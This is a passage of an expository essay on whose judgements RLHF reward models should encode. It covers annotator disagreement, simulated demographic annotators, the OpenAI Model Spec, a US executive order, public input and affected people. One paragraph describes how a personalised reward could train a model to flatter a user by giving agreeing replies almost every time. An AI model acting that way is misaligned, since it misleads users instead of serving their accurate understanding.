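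The low accuracy for the worst tenth may be due to chance rather than to the model serving them badly. If everyone's choices were equally predictable, at 65%, and the test included ten pairs per person, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. PRISM has roughly that many test pairs per person when researchers set aside half of the data. To find people whose choices a model really predicts badly, researchers would have to identify them on one set of pairs and measure the model's accuracy for them on another.

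A developer could also choose whose judgement counts based on the text. Fleisig and colleagues trained one model to identify the group that a potentially offensive text targets and another to predict how annotators from that group would rate it. The combined system predicted the targeted group's average ratings 22% more accurately than a model without information about annotators. A policy trained on these predictions would avoid what the targeted group finds offensive, even if most annotators didn't mind it. This approach works for insults but not for texts that target no one, such as poems or productivity tips.

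### Simulated annotators

When a pool has few annotators from some group, a developer might ask a language model to answer as a member of that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models and about 43,000 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. They measured how closely a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched a group's actual ratings, with 1 being a perfect match.

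Without a demographic profile, the instruction-tuned models agreed more with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their agreement with Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.074 equals moving about 30% of the probability one step further from the real ratings. For Black women, agreement on offensiveness fell by 0.087.

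The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile of a Black annotator raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Some of the loss instead occurs because the model's offensiveness ratings were already too high. Raising them further worsens agreement, even if the group really does give higher ratings. The models' politeness ratings started too low, so profiles that raised them usually improved agreement, whether or not the group's own ratings were above average.

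Giving base models a profile, by contrast, improved their agreement with every group on average. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning introduced the problem. But tuned models still agreed with people better overall, so switching to a base model could add more error than it removes.

These results concern ratings of single texts. If a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings for both continuations in a pair by the same amount, the model's choice between them wouldn't change. The study doesn't measure how much such labels would distort preference data, but it gives no reason to trust them unchecked.

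In the reweighting example, the small group supplied 100 of 1,000 labels, so a developer would have to add about 286 simulated ones to bring its share to 30%. Almost three quarters of the group's labels would then come from a language model. If the simulated annotators chose A 35% of the time, instead of the real group's 20%, A would win 51% of all comparisons instead of 48%, and the policy would again favour A. Counting the simulated labels as real when calculating the standard error would also make this wrong answer look more certain, because the dataset would be larger.

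A developer can check simulated labels by comparing them with labels that real people from the group give to the same pairs. A few people aren't enough, because their labels may not represent the group's, which is also why large weights are risky. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting shouldn't replace recruiting annotators from the relevant groups.

Simulated judgements may be more useful for estimating how contested a choice is than for speaking on behalf of a group. Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times and used the split to set a margin $m$:

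$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.6 if they split eight to two, and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model therefore learns larger gaps for pairs on which the simulated judges agree. For prompts with several possible correct answers, its correlation with people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 in a test of 106 pairs. But all ten judgements come from one model, and the researchers warn that such labels could misrepresent some populations. The reward also still favours the same continuation for everyone.

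### The costs of knowing more

Developers who condition rewards on annotators have to keep data about them, some of it sensitive. The data Fleisig and colleagues used included annotators' religion, politics and whether they were LGBTQ. Removing names and identifying numbers may not protect annotators, since more than nine in ten combinations of traits and survey answers in that dataset belonged to only one person. Questions about online habits are less intrusive and predicted ratings as well as the traits did, but detailed answers can still identify people.

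Conditioning on traits also treats a group's tendency as if it applied to every member. If 60% of older annotators prefer lists, a reward conditioned only on age gives lists a bonus of 0.41 for older users. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy then gives these users lists 98% of the time, although 40% of their choices favour prose. A reward based on an individual's own choices avoids this error when there are enough choices to learn from.

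But the same arithmetic applies to flattery. If someone picks the reply that agrees with them in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, their personal policy would produce such a reply 98% of the time. Other people's choices could offset this preference in a pooled reward but not in a personal one, so a developer may want to keep some qualities, such as accuracy, outside the part that adapts to the user.

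Finally, representing disagreement takes more labels. Padmakumar and colleagues say their margin would ideally be based on several human judgements per pair, but they consider relabelling existing datasets too expensive. A developer who can collect 100,000 judgements can cover 100,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs ten times. Collecting 100 judgements from each of 1,000 people gives a better picture of each person, while collecting ten from each of 10,000 gives a better picture of the population.

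## Whose judgements should the reward encode?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should our country admit more refugees?" One continuation sets out the main arguments on each side, another argues for admitting more, and a third declines to discuss the subject and suggests where to read about it. All three are fluent and contain no false statements, but a reward model still has to score them. When annotators check a sum, their choices are evidence about an answer that doesn't depend on them. People have no agreed answer of that kind for the refugee question, so a developer who chooses the annotators partly decides which continuation is best.

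Many prompts are like this, including most in Padmakumar and colleagues' test. Lodoen and Orchard note that there is no single correct way to explain or summarise something, and they worry that a chatbot's text seems to have no author. A reader of the balanced continuation can't see that other people preferred balance, or who they were.

Collecting more judgements doesn't settle whose judgements to collect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) writes that when AI systems learn values from human behaviour instead of following explicit principles, their developers must still decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who act unethically. He argues that studying what people choose can't answer this, because people can be wrong about what they ought to choose.

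The choice of standard also determines which labels count as errors. An annotator who wants the country to admit more refugees can honestly pick the partisan continuation when the developer asks which one they prefer, but the same pick is a mistake when the question is which one is more balanced.

### Why preferences may be the wrong standard

Ordinary RLHF treats people's choices as the standard, which is similar to satisfying what economists call revealed preferences. Gabriel gives several reasons to doubt that standard. People sometimes choose things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how other people should live. People who have had few opportunities may come to expect little. A refugee who is used to being ignored might be content with a continuation that hardly mentions refugees' interests.

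Gabriel then considers what a person would prefer if they were rational and well informed. That would correct misunderstandings, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Another option is to promote the person's interests, such as health, education and good relationships. People agree more about these than about politics, and a balanced continuation may serve a user's interest in understanding the subject. But one person's interests don't determine how to handle conflicts with other people's interests. He therefore favours moral principles that let people direct an AI system within limits that protect others.

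Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards. On this view, a chatbot for schools and one for a campaign's speechwriters should answer the refugee question differently, even if readers would prefer the same answer from both.

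Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge such criticism but expect developers to keep using preference data, because choosing between two texts takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, and the method has made models friendlier and better at understanding requests. These are good reasons to collect choices, but they don't answer the objection. A developer can collect choices without letting preferences define the reward, by asking annotators which continuation better meets a negotiated standard and training the reward model on their answers in the usual way.

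### A standard written by the developer

At present, the developer usually writes such a standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, to minimise harm, and to choose sensible defaults for everything else.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks instructions. Users can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can override defaults, some more easily than others. The model may infer a preferred tone or style from context, but it should give up objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI doesn't want the model to lose objectivity gradually, without the user noticing.

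The blogger thezvi lists the rules in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By default, the model should take an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. No topic is off limits unless a safety rule excludes it. For a plain question about refugees, these rules favour the balanced continuation over the partisan one and the one that declines to answer. If the user asks for the best case for admitting more refugees, the rules favour the partisan continuation. Another rule forbids helping with targeted political manipulation and could exclude a version written to exploit the fears of a particular group of voters.

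These rules also limit what a reward model fitted to an individual user should learn. It may learn from the user's past choices to favour short answers, but it shouldn't learn to favour unrequested arguments for the user's own side.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinion.

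OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make between values. Publishing the rules also lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a mistake or a policy, and criticise it accordingly. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases as well as general principles, and it includes worked examples for difficult prompts. Annotators can also check a choice against the text instead of guessing what the company wants.

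The main objection is about who decides. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version, but outsiders can only comment. Ali and colleagues warn that small groups of developers often define the norms for AI systems, and that fixed principles can exclude views the developers don't share.

OpenAI replies that it leaves most choices to users and to the companies that build on its models. It doesn't want a model to disobey instructions because of the company's own view of what is good for society, since OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable answer for users who give explicit instructions, but someone who just asks about refugees gets the default that OpenAI chose.

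Under this default, whoever writes or scores the balanced continuation must still decide which positions belong in it. It could compare a small increase in refugee numbers with no increase, or include open borders and a complete ban. Each version would look balanced to some readers and slanted to others. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* similarly argues that OpenAI can't separate "important context" from controversy. The Spec narrows the disagreement between annotators, but their politics can still affect which version they consider balanced.

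Readers can learn from the Spec which continuation OpenAI wants to reward, but not how much its reward models favour that continuation. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that its released models don't fully match it. OpenAI also deliberately leaves the details of training out of the Spec.

### A standard set by a government buyer

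In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and honest about uncertainty when users ask for facts or analysis. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Companies can show they are open about such judgements by disclosing system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), specifications or evaluations.

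Under both the order and OpenAI's Spec, a model may argue one side of the refugee question if the user asks it to, but its developer shouldn't train it to do so unprompted. The order applies only to federal purchases, although a company with one model for all its customers may find it simplest to meet the standard everywhere.

The word "intentionally" makes the neutrality principle hard to apply to reward models. A political lean can come from annotators' tastes, the starting model or the selection of texts, without anyone at the company intending it. If a developer discovers such a lean and leaves it in place, does that count as intending it? Correcting it would also take a deliberate decision about where neutral lies.

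Another objection is that the order itself isn't neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which many supporters of such policies would dispute. The order's defenders can reply that a government is entitled to specify what it buys. That justifies a standard for government chatbots, but it doesn't show that the standard is neutral or would suit other users.

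### The user

Letting users decide avoids the need for one standard. They know why they asked, and for many requests nobody else has a stake in the answer. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI doubts that any single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone. If one person wants a speech in favour of admitting more refugees and another wants a list of arguments for a class, a reward that adapts to each can serve both.

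Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* that users should be able to personalise models within limits set by society and by the organisations that provide the models. They see benefits in models that fit people's needs and values, but want limits because personalisation also carries risks, including loss of privacy and the reinforcement of a person's existing beliefs.

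Politics is a difficult case for personalisation. Suppose a reward model learns that a user slightly prefers answers that favour admitting refugees. As earlier sections showed, training a policy on a slight preference can make it write such answers almost every time. Each user might be satisfied, but supporters and opponents would get different accounts of the subject without having asked for them. OpenAI's requirement of an explicit instruction prevents this, but it doesn't help if a user asks to hear only one side every time.

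Whether that is a problem depends on whether a political answer concerns only the user. People are free to buy one-sided newspapers, and a chatbot that refused to write one-sided texts would limit that freedom. But people who read such texts also vote, and their votes affect refugees and everybody else in the country. A developer can let users request one-sided texts and still reject the user's taste as the standard for answers when they haven't requested one.

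### Experts

Specialists are the obvious judges when a continuation makes factual claims. An economist is more likely than a typical annotator to notice that a claim about refugees' effect on wages rests on a single disputed study. A typical annotator might reward the claim because it sounds precise.

The case for moral experts is weaker. Gabriel notes that AI systems could in principle learn good conduct from a moral expert, if one exists and people can identify them. But even if a panel of philosophers agreed about refugees, they couldn't count on persuading everyone else by evidence and argument, because people who reason carefully still hold different moral views. The philosopher John Rawls called this reasonable pluralism. Gabriel warns that building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology could therefore become a form of domination, even if the doctrine were correct.

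Defenders of expert judgement can reply that experts know more than facts. A mediator may know how to describe a dispute so that both sides recognise their own position, and a refugee lawyer may know which careless phrases cause trouble for asylum seekers. This knowledge is a good reason to consult experts about how to write the balanced continuation, but it doesn't give them the right to decide that balance is better than advocacy.

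The facts and values in a continuation are also hard to separate. Two economists can agree that admitting more refugees would slightly raise both rents and tax revenue, but still disagree about which to mention first. Their answers will draw on their expertise if the developer asks only whether each statement is true, but will also reflect their politics if it asks which continuation is better.

### A representative public

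Members of the public have a different claim to decide, because they have to live with the results. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it.

All of these decisions can change the result. Suppose a representative sample ranks the three continuations as follows.

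| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | Partisan | Balanced | Declining |
| 35% | Balanced | Declining | Partisan |
| 20% | Declining | Balanced | Partisan |

If annotators pick the best of the three, the partisan continuation wins with 45%. The fitted reward puts it ln(45/35), or about 0.25, above the balanced one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy favours it by about 12 to 1. If annotators compare two at a time, the balanced continuation gets the highest reward, because it beats the partisan one 55% to 45% and the declining one 80% to 20%. The partisan continuation also loses to the declining one. The sample represents the public equally well in both cases.

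Gabriel mentions the "impossibility theorems" of social choice theory, which show that every rule for combining individual rankings breaks some mild condition of reasonableness. But he distinguishes constantly adding up people's preferences from asking people to discuss and vote on principles, and argues that a vote can give principles legitimacy because people have endorsed them.

In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through an online platform. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it, using an AI labeller to apply the principles. For comparison, they trained another model on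 principles written by Anthropic. Sana and colleagues later used the public principles to test their own models.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories, such as race and age, and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious subjects positively where the other model refused. In the refugee example, this suggests that the public's principles made the continuation that declines to answer less likely.

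The two constitutions differed in wording and length as well as in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show that public participation itself reduced bias. The participants supplied principles, which the researchers edited and a language model interpreted. The participants didn't compare the finished models' replies for the training data. Because the method favoured principles with broad support, it was better suited to finding common ground than to settling disputes. Americans who disagree about refugees may agree that an AI system should be balanced but still disagree about whether a particular continuation is balanced.

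### OpenAI's survey of 2025

When OpenAI updated the Spec in February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August, it published its *Collective alignment* study, in which about 1,000 participants in 19 countries judged continuations directly. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four continuations, explained their ranking, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. Three of the continuations represented different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

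To compare people's rankings with the Spec, the researchers had the language model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same continuations according to it. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average is therefore least informative about subjects like refugees, where a developer most needs guidance.

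The 80% also reflects more than agreement with the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might rank continuations much as people do even without the Spec. Having the model rank the same continuations without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from it. If agreement were still 78%, for instance, the Spec would have contributed little.

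The researchers then looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' views. In one approach, a language model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether it made the ranking model agree with people more often. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed.

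OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports that the changes covered guidelines for political content. OpenAI's own account describes changes to the Spec but includes no measurements of how they affected any model's behaviour. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant.

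OpenAI's reasons for caution show a weakness of judging texts one at a time. A participant may like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a chatbot produced millions of them, each aimed at a different reader. OpenAI weighed that risk in its internal review. Participants could have weighed it too if the researchers had explained it and given them time to discuss it. OpenAI accepts that it needs methods that allow more deliberation.

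The survey therefore let the public advise OpenAI but not make the decisions. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over rules that users can't override. The sample also wasn't representative of the world. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and everyone had to read English.

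### The people a text affects

Even a representative sample of the country's citizens would contain few refugees, and none of the people still hoping to be admitted. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel (2025) presents an argument, developed with Geoffrey Keeling, that developers must be able to justify the operation of AI systems to the people affected by them. He thinks the common aims of following users' intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless" do not meet this requirement, and give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties whose interests conflict.

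Ordinary preference data can't include objections from people outside the annotator pool. For example, a user who wants a text that describes refugees as criminals is satisfied when the model writes one, and annotators who share the user's views may be too. Refugees have a legitimate complaint, but they never see the comparison.

It is hard to decide who is affected and how much. Refugees have a stake in how a chatbot answers, but so do residents who compete with them for housing and workers in crowded schools. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, someone who might be sent back to persecution has a stronger claim than someone who might pay slightly higher rent, but the weaker claim still counts.

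That rule is easier to apply to a decision about asylum than to a continuation. One chatbot answer will hardly ever change whether a particular person is admitted. Any influence comes from many similar answers over time, and nobody can say how much of it falls on each affected person. People have a much clearer claim not to be insulted, because the insult is in the text itself. Affected people therefore seem best placed to judge whether a continuation demeans or endangers them, but less obviously entitled to decide whether the chatbot should support their side of a political dispute.

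In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds that when AI systems operate in settings where norms of justice apply, their effects on the worst-off members of society need particular attention. This differs from the technical rule of maximising the reward of the worst-off group, because the group with the lowest reward could be wealthy people who find balanced answers dull. Their dissatisfaction would not be evidence of poverty or persecution.

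### Principles that opponents could accept

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different values could each endorse for their own reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A supporter and an opponent of admitting more refugees might both accept that a chatbot should report facts accurately, describe each position in terms its holders would recognise, and not argue for either side unless asked. The supporter may expect the facts to favour refugees, while the opponent may want protection from a developer with liberal views.

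He sees human rights as a promising source of such principles, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things. They would exclude a text that incites violence against refugees, but they wouldn't help rank the balanced, partisan and declining continuations. Rights to goods such as education and health care offer more guidance, but they have less support.

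People can also agree on a principle's wording but disagree about its meaning. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues (2019), which found that the documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them. For the refugee question, "be fair" could mean giving each side equal space or giving more space to the people with most to lose. Private companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were under-represented.

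Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they don't need to agree already. Someone who might turn out to be a refugee, an opponent of immigration or a tenant facing higher rent would have reason to reject a chatbot that is partisan by default, since it might be partisan against them. They might prefer a balanced answer to no answer because they would want the information, although someone very worried about errors could prefer no answer.

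Gabriel expects different principles for different uses of AI, but thinks people behind a veil of ignorance would probably agree on safety and some human control. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence* that impartial deliberation could help people choose the principles and also help AI systems reason efficiently about moral questions.

Nobody stands behind the veil, so a developer, a philosopher or a language model has to imagine what people would choose there, and may imagine them choosing what it already favours. Gabriel responds to this problem by combining the thought experiment with real consultation. He wants a process that is fair, includes everyone willing to cooperate, and produces detailed principles that people still support after seeing them in use. He also wants the principles to be open to revision, because people in the past widely accepted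 practices that now look like serious injustices.

Instead of asking annotators "Which do you prefer?", the developer could ask "Would you accept this as the standard answer for everybody, including people who disagree with you?" Suppose 80% of supporters and 75% of opponents would accept the balanced continuation, while 90% of supporters and 15% of opponents would accept the partisan one. If the developer scored each continuation by the lower of its two percentages, the balanced one would win. Unlike fitted rewards, the percentages have a common zero point, so the developer can compare them between groups. Annotators could still answer strategically, and the developer would have to decide which groups count, since requiring every small faction to agree might leave only the declining continuation.

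### Different judges for different questions

The proposals conflict less if no single group has to judge everything. According to Ali and colleagues, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates how to define a value such as fairness from who defines it. Who defines it could depend on the value. Experts could check a continuation's facts, users could choose its length and tone, and people it describes could help decide whether it demeans them.

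Annotators already seem able to judge these qualities separately. In Ali and colleagues' data, 20.8% of the responses that participants considered emotionally aware were also rated toxic, and 33.5% were rated stereotypically biased. A response can be warm towards the user and still insult somebody else. A single question about which response is better would force annotators to combine these judgements, and their answers would not show how they did so.

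The developer would then have to combine the judgements itself, and adding up the scores isn't always appropriate. Suppose a user gives an insulting answer about refugees a taste score of 3 and a courteous answer a score of 1, while affected people score the harm at 1.5 for the first and 0 for the second. Taste minus harm gives 1.5 and 1, so the insulting answer wins. The developer could instead set a limit on harm:

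$$\max_y \; r_{\text{user}}(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x,y) \leq h_{\max},$$

where $r_{\text{user}}$ is the user's reward, $h$ is the harm score and $h_{\max}$ is the limit. With a limit of 1, the courteous answer wins however much the user enjoys the other one. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist aggregation in this way. He also notes a practical problem, which is that training methods with such constraints need them fully specified in advance and tend to respect them only approximately.

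Disagreement about taste may not need a collective decision. Ali and colleagues summarise three options that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024: a model can offer several reasonable responses, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or match the distribution of views in a population. A user who wants a poem can choose a perspective or style. For the refugee question, the first option resembles the balanced continuation, and the second allows a partisan one on request. The third would give different users different partisan answers in proportion to public opinion, which might represent the population accurately but would show each user only one side.

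Some judgements don't fit neatly into accuracy, taste or harm. One continuation might use "asylum seekers" where another uses "illegal migrants". A lawyer may see a factual error in the second term, because people who have applied for asylum can have a legal right to stay while they wait for a decision. A user may see a choice of style, and an asylum seeker may see an insult. Before the developer can choose the right judges, someone has to decide which kind of judgement it is, and people who disagree about refugees are likely to disagree about that too.
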